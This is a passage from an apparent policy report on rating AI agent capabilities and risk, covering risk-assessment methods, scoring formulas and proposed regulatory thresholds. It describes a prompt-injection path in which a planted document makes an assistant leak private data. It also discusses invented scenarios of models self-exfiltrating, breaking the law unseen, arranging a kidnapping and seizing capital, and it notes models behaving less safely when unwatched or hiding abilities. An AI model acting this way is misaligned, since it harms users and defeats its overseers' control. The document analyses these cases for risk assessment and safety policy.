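A strong correlation between the three parts across models can help an assessor decide which tests to run first, but it can't justify leaving one out, because the assessor judges one system at a time and unusual systems matter most. The logical link between the parts helps catch errors. If a system scores very high on pursuing varied, long-term goals but very low on understanding, either a test has gone wrong or the goals were less varied than they seemed.

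Engineering separability matters more than either, because people change systems after testing them. Each component of the informal four-way split can sit in a different subsystem. In the backup task, a monitoring program could supply the map of the network, a language model could make the plan, an account on the server could give the access needed to carry it out, and the company could provide the goal. A developer could then replace any one of these without retraining the others. Some agents already work this way, such as those that write a game's rules into a program and use it to plan.

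An assessor can test for this by changing one part at a time. If a correct map of the network raises the backup agent's success rate from 20% to 70%, most of its failures came from poor understanding, and anyone who gave it a map could prevent them. If the map makes no difference but installing the missing program does, the agent failed because it could not get the program itself.

Removing one of the three parts is less reliable than adding one. A company might withhold the network map to limit what the agent can do, but a capable model can use general knowledge of networks and ordinary commands to work out the layout. The assessor should therefore remove the map and let the agent run for a while. If the agent produces a new map, withholding the original has slowed it down without removing its understanding.

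## Combining the parts into an estimate of risk

A capability profile describes what a system can do, but someone deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Systems with the same profile can pose very different risks, depending on what they have access to.

### From ratings to a probability

Probabilistic risk assessment is a standard way to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to the accident and estimate how likely each step is. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

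*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Engineers studying a power grid can combine the known failure rates of its generators and breakers, but nobody has such rates for the inside of a neural network, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody listed. The paper therefore has assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

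The assessment starts from a list of a system's "aspects", which are its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances. A fourth category covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed. The online version of the list, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, has entries close to all three parts of the split. "World model richness" and "situational awareness" belong to understanding, "autonomous system extension" resembles adaptation, and "persistence of intent" is one element of goal pursuit.

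The assessor traces a path from each aspect, through intermediate steps, to a harm. In one example, the path to a loss of privacy starts with an assistant's ability to add outside documents to its store of knowledge. An attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions. The assistant files the document, retrieves it later while answering an ordinary question, and follows the instructions by sending private data to an outsider.

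The backup agent illustrates the whole procedure. Suppose its profile is strong on adaptation and goal pursuit, but it misreads an unfamiliar network about one time in ten. The assessor next describes the deployment. The administrator's password is still in the old configuration file, an employee reviews some of the agent's commands, and the live database holds a month of customer records that have not been backed up.

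Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing paths forwards from what the system can do and backwards from the harms people fear. The assessor might find the accident below by working backwards from the loss of the customer records. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Probability | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets an administrator's rights | 0.5 | Adaptation, and how well the company protects its passwords |
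| It mistakes the live database for the old one | 0.1 | Understanding |
| It tries to delete that database to make room | 0.5 | Goal pursuit, since a careful agent leaves irreversible steps until last |
| Nobody stops the command | 0.2 | Human review |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.005, or one job in 200. If losing the records would cost the company $1 million, the expected loss is $5,000 per job.

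The result is much less certain than it looks. If each probability could be off by a factor of two, the answer could lie anywhere between 0.03% and 8%. The extremes require all four errors to be in the same direction, and independent errors partly cancel, so a range of about 0.1% to 2% is more reasonable. The ratings behind the probabilities may also be wrong, for example if the agent recognized the test and behaved differently.

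The steps also affect one another. Without the employee's review, the last probability rises from 0.2 to 1 and the total from 0.5% to 2.5%. Shang and colleagues found that many models that had acted safely stopped doing so once nobody could check their actions, so the third probability would probably rise too, bringing the total above 2.5%.

In this accident, better understanding makes the agent safer and better adaptation makes it more dangerous. But if an attacker takes over the agent to steal the records, better understanding makes it more dangerous too, because it helps the attacker find them. Wisakanto and colleagues call harm from a system that succeeds at something people don't want a "competence-based" hazard, and harm from one that fails at something they do want an "incompetence-based" hazard. They expect competence to cause the larger harms but also warn about mixtures of the two.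 The deleted database is a mixture, because the agent is good at getting access but bad at knowing what it has access to.

Assessors can look for paths that nobody has thought of by imagining one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system, while holding everything else fixed. For example, they could raise the backup agent's adaptation to see at what level it starts finding passwords. They then repeat the exercise for pairs of aspects. This method covers many possibilities in less detail, and Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgement for the steps that run through society, so the final bands depend heavily on the quality of that judgement.

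### How the combination rule changes the ranking

Tracing paths takes time, and an assessor with many systems to examine may want a single score to decide which to examine first. Different rules for calculating that score can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, on scales from 0 to 1 for understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit, profile A might be rated (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) and profile B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

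| Rule | A | B | Riskier | Assumption about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | A | Strength in one part makes up for weakness in another |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.22 | B | Harm needs all three parts, and each rating acts like an independent chance of success |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | B | The weakest part limits the harm, however strong the others are |

None of the rules is correct for every kind of harm. If an agent has to break into a network before it can do damage, A's poor adaptation holds it back, so the product or the minimum is a sensible choice. If the company has already given the agent all the access it needs, adaptation hardly matters. The assessor should then compare the other two ratings, and A is well ahead on both.

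Small rating errors can also change the ranking. Under the product rule, A ranks above B if its adaptation is rated 0.27 instead of 0.20, and few tests are precise enough to tell those ratings apart.

An assessor can also apply the product rule without realizing it. If each band on the scale stands for a tenfold increase, the band numbers act as logarithms of the underlying ratings. Averaging them always ranks profiles in the same order as multiplying the ratings themselves.

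Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying every factor together by default. A zero anywhere would make the whole score zero, and that is often wrong. For example, a system with no tools scores zero for direct access, but it can still affect the world through people who act on its advice. They offer a more flexible formula as an illustration:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

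- The z's are the ratings.
- The first sum adds up the ratings, each multiplied by a weight bᵢ.
- The second sum adds up the products of every pair of ratings, with weights bᵢⱼ, so that two strengths can reinforce each other.
- b₀ sets the starting level, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a score between 0 and 1.

With equal positive weights within each sum, this formula ranks A above B. A's ratings add up to 2.0 and B's to 1.8, while the products of each pair of ratings add up to 1.17 for A and 1.08 for B. So B isn't the riskier profile even when pairs of strengths reinforce each other. Ranking B higher requires the stronger assumption that harm needs all three parts at once. Sienicki and Sienicki haven't calibrated the weights, so the formula can't show which assumption is true.

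### Leaving the ratings uncombined

One way to avoid choosing a rule is to show every rating and leave the reader to combine them. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, do this with a radar chart, which has a spoke for each rating and a line joining the marks. A user reads short descriptions of levels 0 to 5 and picks the closest match on eight dimensions:

- how far the system works without explicit instructions
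- how well it adapts to uncertainty and change
- how many kinds of task it performs
- how complex those tasks are
- how varied its environment is
- how fast its environment changes
- how little human intervention it needs
- how little human monitoring it receives

The user also records a reason for each choice. When two levels seem to fit equally well, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one to avoid underestimating risk.

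The chart combines a system's abilities with its deployment, which helps reveal dangers that come from a mismatch between the two. One person who tried the method gave the example of a rigidly specified system in a fast-changing setting, where neither rating is alarming alone. Porter and colleagues add that users can seldom check very complex tasks in real time, so a high rating for task complexity is a reason not to rely on human monitoring. But none of the chart's dimensions covers understanding, and "adaptiveness" means coping with change, not gaining new actions.

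Sixteen researchers and practitioners tested the method in two rounds. In the first round, four of the seven found the process easy enough. After revisions, all nine in the second round did. Porter and colleagues counted "some effort" as easy enough. Fifteen of the sixteen thought the method could be useful in their work. The questionnaire measured usability and usefulness, so the results are not evidence that the charts predict accidents or that two people would give the same system similar ratings.

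A radar chart can also suggest an unintended total, because readers tend to notice the area of the enclosed shape. That area depends on the order of the spokes. If a system scores 5 on four neighbouring spokes and 0 on the other four, the area is about 26.5, but if the same scores alternate around the chart, the area is zero. Porter and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't necessarily better. A global risk score, which they mention only as a possible future use, would need a separate rule for combining the levels.

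### Scoring each action as it comes

A company running thousands of agents can't study a chart before every action. AURA, a different project from the AURA-Eval test described earlier, produces a score while the agent works. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, have a language model rate a proposed action for risk, with people stepping in when the case is unclear. The model gives a rating from 0 to 1 on each dimension, such as privacy, consent or reversibility, in each relevant context. The score is a weighted average:

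γ = 100 × Σ u × (Σ p × s) / Σ u

Here, s is the risk rating for one dimension in one context, p is the weight of that context, and u is the weight of the dimension. In a sample set of thresholds, the agent may go ahead if γ is below 30, needs safeguards if γ is between 30 and 60, and must ask a person if γ is 60 or above.

An average can hide a single severe danger. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and the risk is scored from 0 to 1 on ten equally weighted dimensions. If reversibility scores 1 and the other nine score 0.1, the average is 19 out of 100, low enough for the agent to proceed without asking. Satta Chiris and Mishra guard against this by also calculating the variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread across the dimensions. If the average is low but the variance is high, the company knows to look at the outliers.

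The variance doesn't measure uncertainty, although the sample output lists it under that heading. If a language model had no basis for rating an action's risk and gave every dimension 0.5, the variance would be zero.

Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the method with an agent that signs its user up to websites. Submitting a form scores 58, with the highest ratings for consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72), so the agent confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity. If that score weights the example's five dimensions equally, doubling the weight of consent would raise it to 62, and a person would have to decide. The weights matter as much as the ratings here, and one worked example isn't enough to establish which weights are right.

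To save time, AURA stores its scores and reuses them for similar actions. A user who keeps approving sign-ups can also let later low-risk ones go ahead automatically. This makes the agent less annoying to use, but a mistaken score could affect many later actions.

### Cutting a long list down to size

Some organizations care more about which safeguards to install than about scoring a system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for this purpose. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In the framework, "capabilities" are the kinds of action a system can take on its own, such as running code, making payments or managing files.

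An organization first lists a system's components, design and capabilities. It then looks up each one in a register that links it to ways it could fail, the harm that could follow and the controls that would help. The failure may come from the agent, an attacker or a faulty tool. Staff rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and must deal with every risk that meets a minimum score on both.

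Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 possible risks. Its company keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. A coding agent that builds and deploys web apps has 48 possible risks. Its company is more cautious and sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 risks. Part of the difference between 10 and 25 comes from the lower minimum for likelihood, so the counts don't measure how much riskier the coding agent is.

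Requiring a minimum score on both scales can exclude a larger risk and keep a smaller one. If each step on either scale means a tenfold increase, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 has ten times the expected harm of a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The research assistant's company would ignore the larger risk and install controls for the smaller one. An organization could avoid this by adding a rule that no catastrophic risk is excluded merely because it is unlikely.

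Khoo and colleagues advise organizations to keep a risk in the register only if research or real incidents support it. This makes the register more credible but leaves out harms that nobody has seen yet, which Wisakanto and colleagues try particularly hard to find. The register also lists risks one by one, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of capabilities can leave further risk after all controls are in place. They leave empirical testing of the risks and controls to future work.

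### Different paths need different parts

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that one formula can't cover every route to catastrophe. They keep five properties of a system apart. Besides capability and autonomy, these are:

- *Access* is the set of channels through which it can affect the world.
- *Persistence* is how long its activity continues, through memory or scheduled work, for example.
- *Strategic competence* is skill at anticipating how others will respond and changing plans accordingly.

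They then list the factors that seem most relevant to each route. "Safeguards" here means how weak the protections are before a catastrophe.

| Route to catastrophe | Properties of the system | Other factors |
|---|---|---|
| A system acts against its developers' intentions | All five | Degree of misalignment; safeguards |
| People misuse a system | Capability; access | Severity of the misuse; safeguards |
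| An organization fails to manage a system | Capability; access | Weakness of the organization; safeguards |
| Competitors rush a system into use | Capability; access | Pressure to deploy; safeguards |

Only capability, access and safeguards appear on every route, and the last two describe the deployment. An assessor would learn a great deal about the first route from a rating for strategic competence, which draws on both understanding and goal pursuit, but much less about the others. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a factor missing from a row may still matter, and that the routes can combine. For example, competition may weaken safeguards and make misuse easier.

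They also warn that a total can improve while one channel remains badly protected. If a company halves the risk from nine minor faults but leaves an administrator's password in a public file, its total improves even though an attacker can still log in with that password.

Their treatment of severity separates a catastrophe from a permanent loss, such as extinction or the irreversible end of human control:

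risk of permanent loss = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term covers people gradually handing decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back, without a disaster occurring. An assessor who looks only for disasters would leave this term out.

Looking only at the recovery rate can also mislead. Suppose humanity would recover from 90 of 100 possible catastrophes, and a safeguard prevents 60 of those 90 and two of the other ten. The recovery rate falls from 90% to 79%, even though the number of permanent losses falls from ten to eight.

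Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and don't claim to have tested their scheme. The scheme is most useful as a check on other methods, because an assessor using it must specify which route a score refers to.

### When people supply the missing part

A low rating on one part reduces the risk little if people can supply what the system lacks. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. But people already plan and seek power, so a system that only carries out tasks extremely well could be dangerous if they used it. An intelligence agency, for instance, might use one to break into foreign networks, while the agency's staff decided when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, relied on its makers for its goals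 and strategy.

If a user gives both systems in the illustrative profiles the access they lack, adaptation effectively rises to 0.9 in each. A becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and B becomes (0.6, 0.9, 0.6). A is now riskier under all three rules, with an average of 0.90 against 0.70, a product of 0.73 against 0.32 and a minimum of 0.9 against 0.6. A ranked as safer under the product and the minimum before only because the scores left out the user's help.

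Assessors should therefore rate the system together with its likely users. Drawing that boundary takes judgement. For example, one person who tested INSYTE asked whether the user of a medical decision tool counted as part of the system. A practical approach is to repeat the assessment for a few kinds of user, such as a careful employee, a careless one and an attacker.

For misuse, the assessor also has to subtract what the user could do without the system. Suppose an expert attacker's chance of success rises from 60% to 65% with the system's help, while a novice's rises from 1% to 20%. The expert remains more dangerous, but the system adds almost four times as much risk when the novice uses it. Testers measure this difference in "human uplift studies", which compare people's performance with and without an AI system.

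The system's own ratings still matter when the estimate includes its users. One person can closely direct only a limited number of systems, but systems that plan for themselves don't have this limit. The threat of prison can also deter people who work with a system, and investigators can look for their communications with it. A company may be able to stop misuse by controlling who has an account, but that would do little about an agent's own mistakes.

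### When less agency is no safer

Four imagined scenarios set in 2028 give reasons to doubt that agency is a single scale running from harmless tools to dangerous agents.

In the first, a financial firm tells a language model to trade with a fixed sum of money. The model has access to much of the firm's data, and some of its best strategies turn out to be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Someone may glance at the trades each day, but the model's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to notice that it is breaking the law.

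In the second, a militant group asks an agent for a plan to force a government to release a prisoner. The agent decides to test whether a kidnapping would work and hires contractors to abduct a stranger, telling them it is a surprise party. The group, unaware of the test, rejects the plan and shuts the agent down, leaving the victim locked in a room without food or water.

In the third scenario, safety testers in a laboratory ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It hides what it is doing and copies itself out of the laboratory. In the fourth, developers tell a system to choose its own goals. It makes money, answers their questions less and less clearly, and ends up controlling almost all the capital on Earth.

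All four systems follow their instructions, at least loosely. The trading model seems to have the least independence, yet it breaks the law at a respectable firm for as long as nobody looks closely. This supports the claim that a system with little agency can do serious harm. Agency may still matter, since the worst outcome comes from the system with the most of it. The scenarios are also invented, so they show what could happen but not how often it would.

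A profile can still help in such cases if the assessor uses it to choose controls. Limiting the trading model's access to customer data would have blocked its illegal strategies, but lowering its autonomy rating would have changed nothing. The kidnapping required the agent to hire people, so requiring a person to approve every payment might have stopped it. The laboratory needed stronger containment and needed to test it before asking a model to escape. In the last case, the developers began by giving up the power to set the system's goals, and improving its understanding or adaptation would not have restored that power.

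## Thresholds and rules based on the parts

Companies and regulators can't assess every deployment from scratch, so they also need rules that set in advance which systems require extra precautions. Some proposals identify these systems by the combination of abilities they have. Others restrict what a system may do, or where people may use it, regardless of its abilities.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

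Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high levels of three properties. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, counts a system as "strong" in each property as follows:

- *Autonomy*: it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
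- *Generality*: it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but a self-driving car doesn't.
- *Intelligence*: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies, but GPT-4 doesn't.

In his view, this combination makes people so effective that a system with all three could replace them outright. A system that lacks one still depends on people. AlphaFold may do its one task better than any biologist, but a person has to decide what to do with the answer.

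The three properties only partly match understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit. Autonomy is closest to goal pursuit. Generality includes learning new tasks, which draws on both understanding and adaptation. Intelligence is a level of performance that a system could reach through any mixture of the parts.

Aguirre turns the properties into five risk tiers. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

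| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
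| RT-4 | Also above a cap on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The cap is 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. Aguirre regards computing as an imperfect stand-in for capability, but one that regulators can measure. He expects the cap to weaken over time. One study he cites found that the computing needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap five years from now would match one that needs almost 100 times as much computing today.

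Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm these systems cause, even if nobody could prove the developers were at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The burden of proof would fall on the company, which knows most about the system.

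A system's tier depends on how many of the properties it is strong in, regardless of which ones. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be in RT-2 because it would be strong in autonomy and intelligence. A general expert system that only answers questions would also be in RT-2, although the two could do very different kinds of harm. Aguirre allows some exceptions. For example, he thinks an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

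A larger difficulty is that the properties tend to rise together. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. His definition of autonomy covers what people could easily make a system do. An expert question-answering model might therefore already belong in RT-3 if a short program could turn it into an agent. This makes the rule hard to evade, but it leaves fewer powerful systems in the middle tiers than a reader would expect from the table. The leading agents of late 2026 are clearly strong in autonomy and generality. Their intelligence is more debatable, because they match or beat experts at mathematics and hacking but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

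An international statement of research priorities from July 2026, with more than 100 contributors, uses the same three axes. Its diagram comes from Aguirre, so it isn't independent support for his argument, but it suggests how developers could reduce each property. They could limit autonomy by confining an agent to a restricted environment, generality by making a model "unlearn" dangerous subjects, and intelligence by choosing a model no more capable than the job requires. The statement covers technical research and sets no legal tiers.

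### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. The limit is meant as an alternative to rules based on training computation, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act (2024), which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A count of training operations does not measure the ability agents gain by reasoning while in use, which is much of their ability.

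Counting the computation an agent uses while running would also be difficult. Several people may run the same agent at once without knowing about each other, and an agent may store the results of one run and use them in another. If the backup agent maps the network on Monday and reuses the map on Tuesday, it isn't obvious which day's total should include the mapping. An agent that keeps learning also has no clear boundary between training and use.

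Regulators could also set rules on the states of the world that an agent brings about. Researchers have developed measures of how much an agent changes its surroundings, but these work mainly in simple settings such as grids. A regulator would also have to know which conditions lead to a catastrophe and be able to observe them. Actions are easier to regulate because designers choose which ones an agent can take, and the agent can record them.

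In its simplest form, the rule is that an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. If all sequences of 1,000 actions have proved safe, the limit becomes 1,001. Osogami's reasoning depends on two assumptions:

- A sequence that has proved safe leaves the world in a safe state.
- No single action can cause a catastrophe from a safe state, so designers must exclude actions such as launching a nuclear weapon.

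Osogami accepts that a longer sequence of actions isn't always more dangerous, but length increases the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, including harmful ones. The simple rule therefore makes no exception for long but harmless sequences. If a backup takes 1,500 actions and the limit is 1,000, the agent has to stop at the limit and consult a person, even if the remaining 500 actions only copy files. It can then continue under close supervision. Regulators could soften the rule by counting only actions that affect the outside world, so that reasoning doesn't count toward the limit. They could also compare sequences by more than their length, which might allow a long routine that closely resembles a proven one.

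If each extra action required a week of safe operation as evidence, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 actions would take more than 17 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but regulators would probably raise the limit in larger steps. Each new limit would then be less like the one already proved safe. Nobody could test every sequence of actions either. An agent with only ten possible actions has a million sequences of six and ten million of seven, so the evidence would have to come from a sample, which could easily miss a rare disaster.

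The definition of an action matters even more. An agent with a command line can put a thousand commands in a script and run it as one action. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its actions are too open-ended for anyone to check individually. Taken strictly, this would rule out the backup agent and most programming agents. The limit also doesn't account for the order of actions, which can matter as much as their number.

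Osogami would add up the actions of agents that work together, so ten agents that take 200 actions each would use up 2,000. He has no solution for agents that help one another by chance.

Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. This would make the rule easier to check than one based on METR's time horizons, because an inspector could compare the limit with a log. The list would still go out of date if the agent gained new actions after approval.

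### Measuring and limiting agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure agency directly. They argue that existing tests mix agency with intelligence, since an agent that completes more tasks may be cleverer, more independent or both. Drawing on several academic fields, they propose three dimensions of agency:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever a particular task requires.
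- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when necessary.

To measure these, they would train probes on a language model's internal activity while it works through many-step scenarios. Other probes would control each dimension through what they call an "agency slider", which makes a small change inside the model:

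h ← h + αv

- h is the model's activity at a chosen layer, written as a list of numbers.
- v is the direction in which that activity shifts as, say, persistence increases.
- α is how far to push the activity in that direction.

Suppose an operator sets persistence to −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a probe reads 0.2, the software adjusts the activity until the reading falls to −0.5. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence, so that it finishes its work reliably without straying from instructions.

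With such a measure, regulators could require tests before deployment, set different limits for different industries and prohibit agency above some ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs validation. They based the approach on a dashboard by Chen and colleagues (2024) that reads and adjusts a chatbot's estimates of user traits such as age or education. The dashboard is some evidence that sliders can work, but an estimate of someone's age is much simpler than persistence over a long task.

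The dimensions are also probably not independent of intelligence. Making reasonable assumptions takes understanding, and finding a new strategy after a failure takes skill at pursuing goals, so turning down persistence might also make an agent less competent. A slider inside the model also would not control the software around it, so a scaffold that restarts the agent whenever it gives up could restore the persistence that the slider removed.

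### Acting on the circumstances

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, wrote a guide for policymakers on preventing a loss of control over AI. They considered rules based on capabilities "intuitive and ideal" but impractical for now, because researchers disagree about three things:

- which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control
- what those capabilities consist of, such as whether a system that escapes must also be able to copy itself
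- how much of each capability is dangerous

There is also no agreed way to account for how abilities combine, so a system could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on the circumstances in which people use a system.

*Deployment context* combines a setting and a task. An AI system that transcribes old military documents is in the same setting as one that helps choose targets, but the consequences of an error are very different. The paper classifies a context as high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond. Its examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. It would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

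A system's *permissions* determine which of its *affordances* it may use. For example, a system might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts. Stix and colleagues advise considering everything each affordance would make possible, then granting the minimum a task requires.

The company with the failed backup could apply this advice in an afternoon. The agent needs to read the live database and write to the backup disk, but it doesn't need to delete either database. The company could give it an account with only those rights and remove the administrator's password from the old configuration file.

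The list of high-stakes contexts has a fairly weak basis because it comes partly from a review of imagined scenarios, two set in infrastructure and two in the military. The advice on access is better founded, as it extends least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security.

Stix and colleagues don't expect these limits to hold indefinitely. Restrictions make systems less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant more access, or find ways around the restrictions. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough ability and access for a malfunction to cause a loss of control. Giving AI systems the right goals wouldn't remove this danger completely, because they could still malfunction.

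### Thresholds that companies and the EU have adopted

Few existing thresholds correspond to a single part of capability. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, with a Google DeepMind framework and two EU documents.

| Document | Version | Threshold or risk factor | Closest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | July 2026 | People rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for goal-directed autonomy and subterfuge | Goal pursuit, combined with circumstances of use |
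| Anthropic's policy | July 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress | None alone |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2025 | People have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially | None alone |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| EU code of practice | 2025 | A model can reason about itself and its situation | Understanding |
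| EU code of practice | 2025 | A model can replicate and adapt autonomously | Adaptation |

Anthropic calls its triggers "capability or usage" thresholds. The one for goal-directed systems applies when those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Because this threshold depends on access and reliance as well as ability, a company could drop back below it by restricting a system's access without changing the model. The research threshold is harder to avoid this way. A company would cross it as soon as its models could do the work of all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, even if it never used them for that.

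Google DeepMind's threshold, which Stix and colleagues quote, depends on what people have already done with a model, so a model could have the necessary ability for months before anyone used it enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has thresholds for abilities that might contribute to a loss of control. But according to Stix and colleagues, companies' thresholds of this kind use different proxies for the danger, and none is defined in terms of losing control.

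The EU's code comes closest to naming the parts, and it requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. It lists self-reasoning and autonomous replication as factors that could contribute to that risk, but experts haven't agreed on the level at which either becomes dangerous. The code also lists propensities, such as seeking power.

Even a precise capability threshold can be hard to apply. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but reported that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,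 which it doesn't commit to following unilaterally.

### Whether to limit the system or its surroundings

The best reason to limit capability is that the limit still works when someone deploys the system carelessly. If a model can't break into networks, neither a careless company nor a thief who steals a copy can use it to do so. Limits on access have to work everywhere people use the system. If 10,000 companies deploy the same agent and 99% set its permissions correctly, 100 companies are still running it with the wrong permissions. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model.

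Limits on capability have this advantage only if they last, and developers still struggle to remove an ability from a finished model. Casper and colleagues (2025) reported that the best unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that keeping dangerous material out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards as methods applied after training did.

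Filtering suits a narrow subject such as virology, but it could not remove planning, because understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit are part of nearly everything that makes an agent useful. A strict limit on any of the three would probably mean not building or releasing the most capable models.

Limits on circumstances are easier to verify than limits on capability. An inspector can log in to the backup agent's account, try to delete a test database and see whether the command fails. A failed capability test is less conclusive, since the model may have hidden its ability. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly argues that regulators should concentrate on the boundaries, instructions and permissions that developers write. It makes this argument about Singapore's 2020 governance framework, which describes some AI systems as having "full control".

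Changing the circumstances can also reduce risk more than improving the agent. In the invented example from the previous section, the agent gained administrator rights in half of all jobs and destroyed the live database in one job in 200. If removing the stored password lowered the share of jobs with administrator rights to 5%, the agent would destroy the database in one job in 2,000. Halving the rate at which it misreads networks would lower the risk only to one job in 400.

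Limiting the circumstances in which a system may be used also leaves useful systems available, because a model barred from operating a power station's controls can still write software elsewhere. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that his limits would also preserve most of the benefits of AI, because narrow systems and general ones that only answer questions could provide them, although medical progress would be slower. This claim was easier to accept in March 2025, when he published the essay, than it is now that many companies use general agents with expert skills.

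Limits on circumstances are the better default, but they work only while the agent can't get around them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against a simulated company network, and although the network had no defenders, the result suggests that ordinary account restrictions may not hold against the most capable systems. Regulators therefore also need a capability threshold, and the most useful one would be based on how well a system can gain access that nobody has given it. A restricted account might be enough for a backup agent below the threshold, but the company would need to keep one above it on a separate machine with a copy of the data and no connection to the live database.
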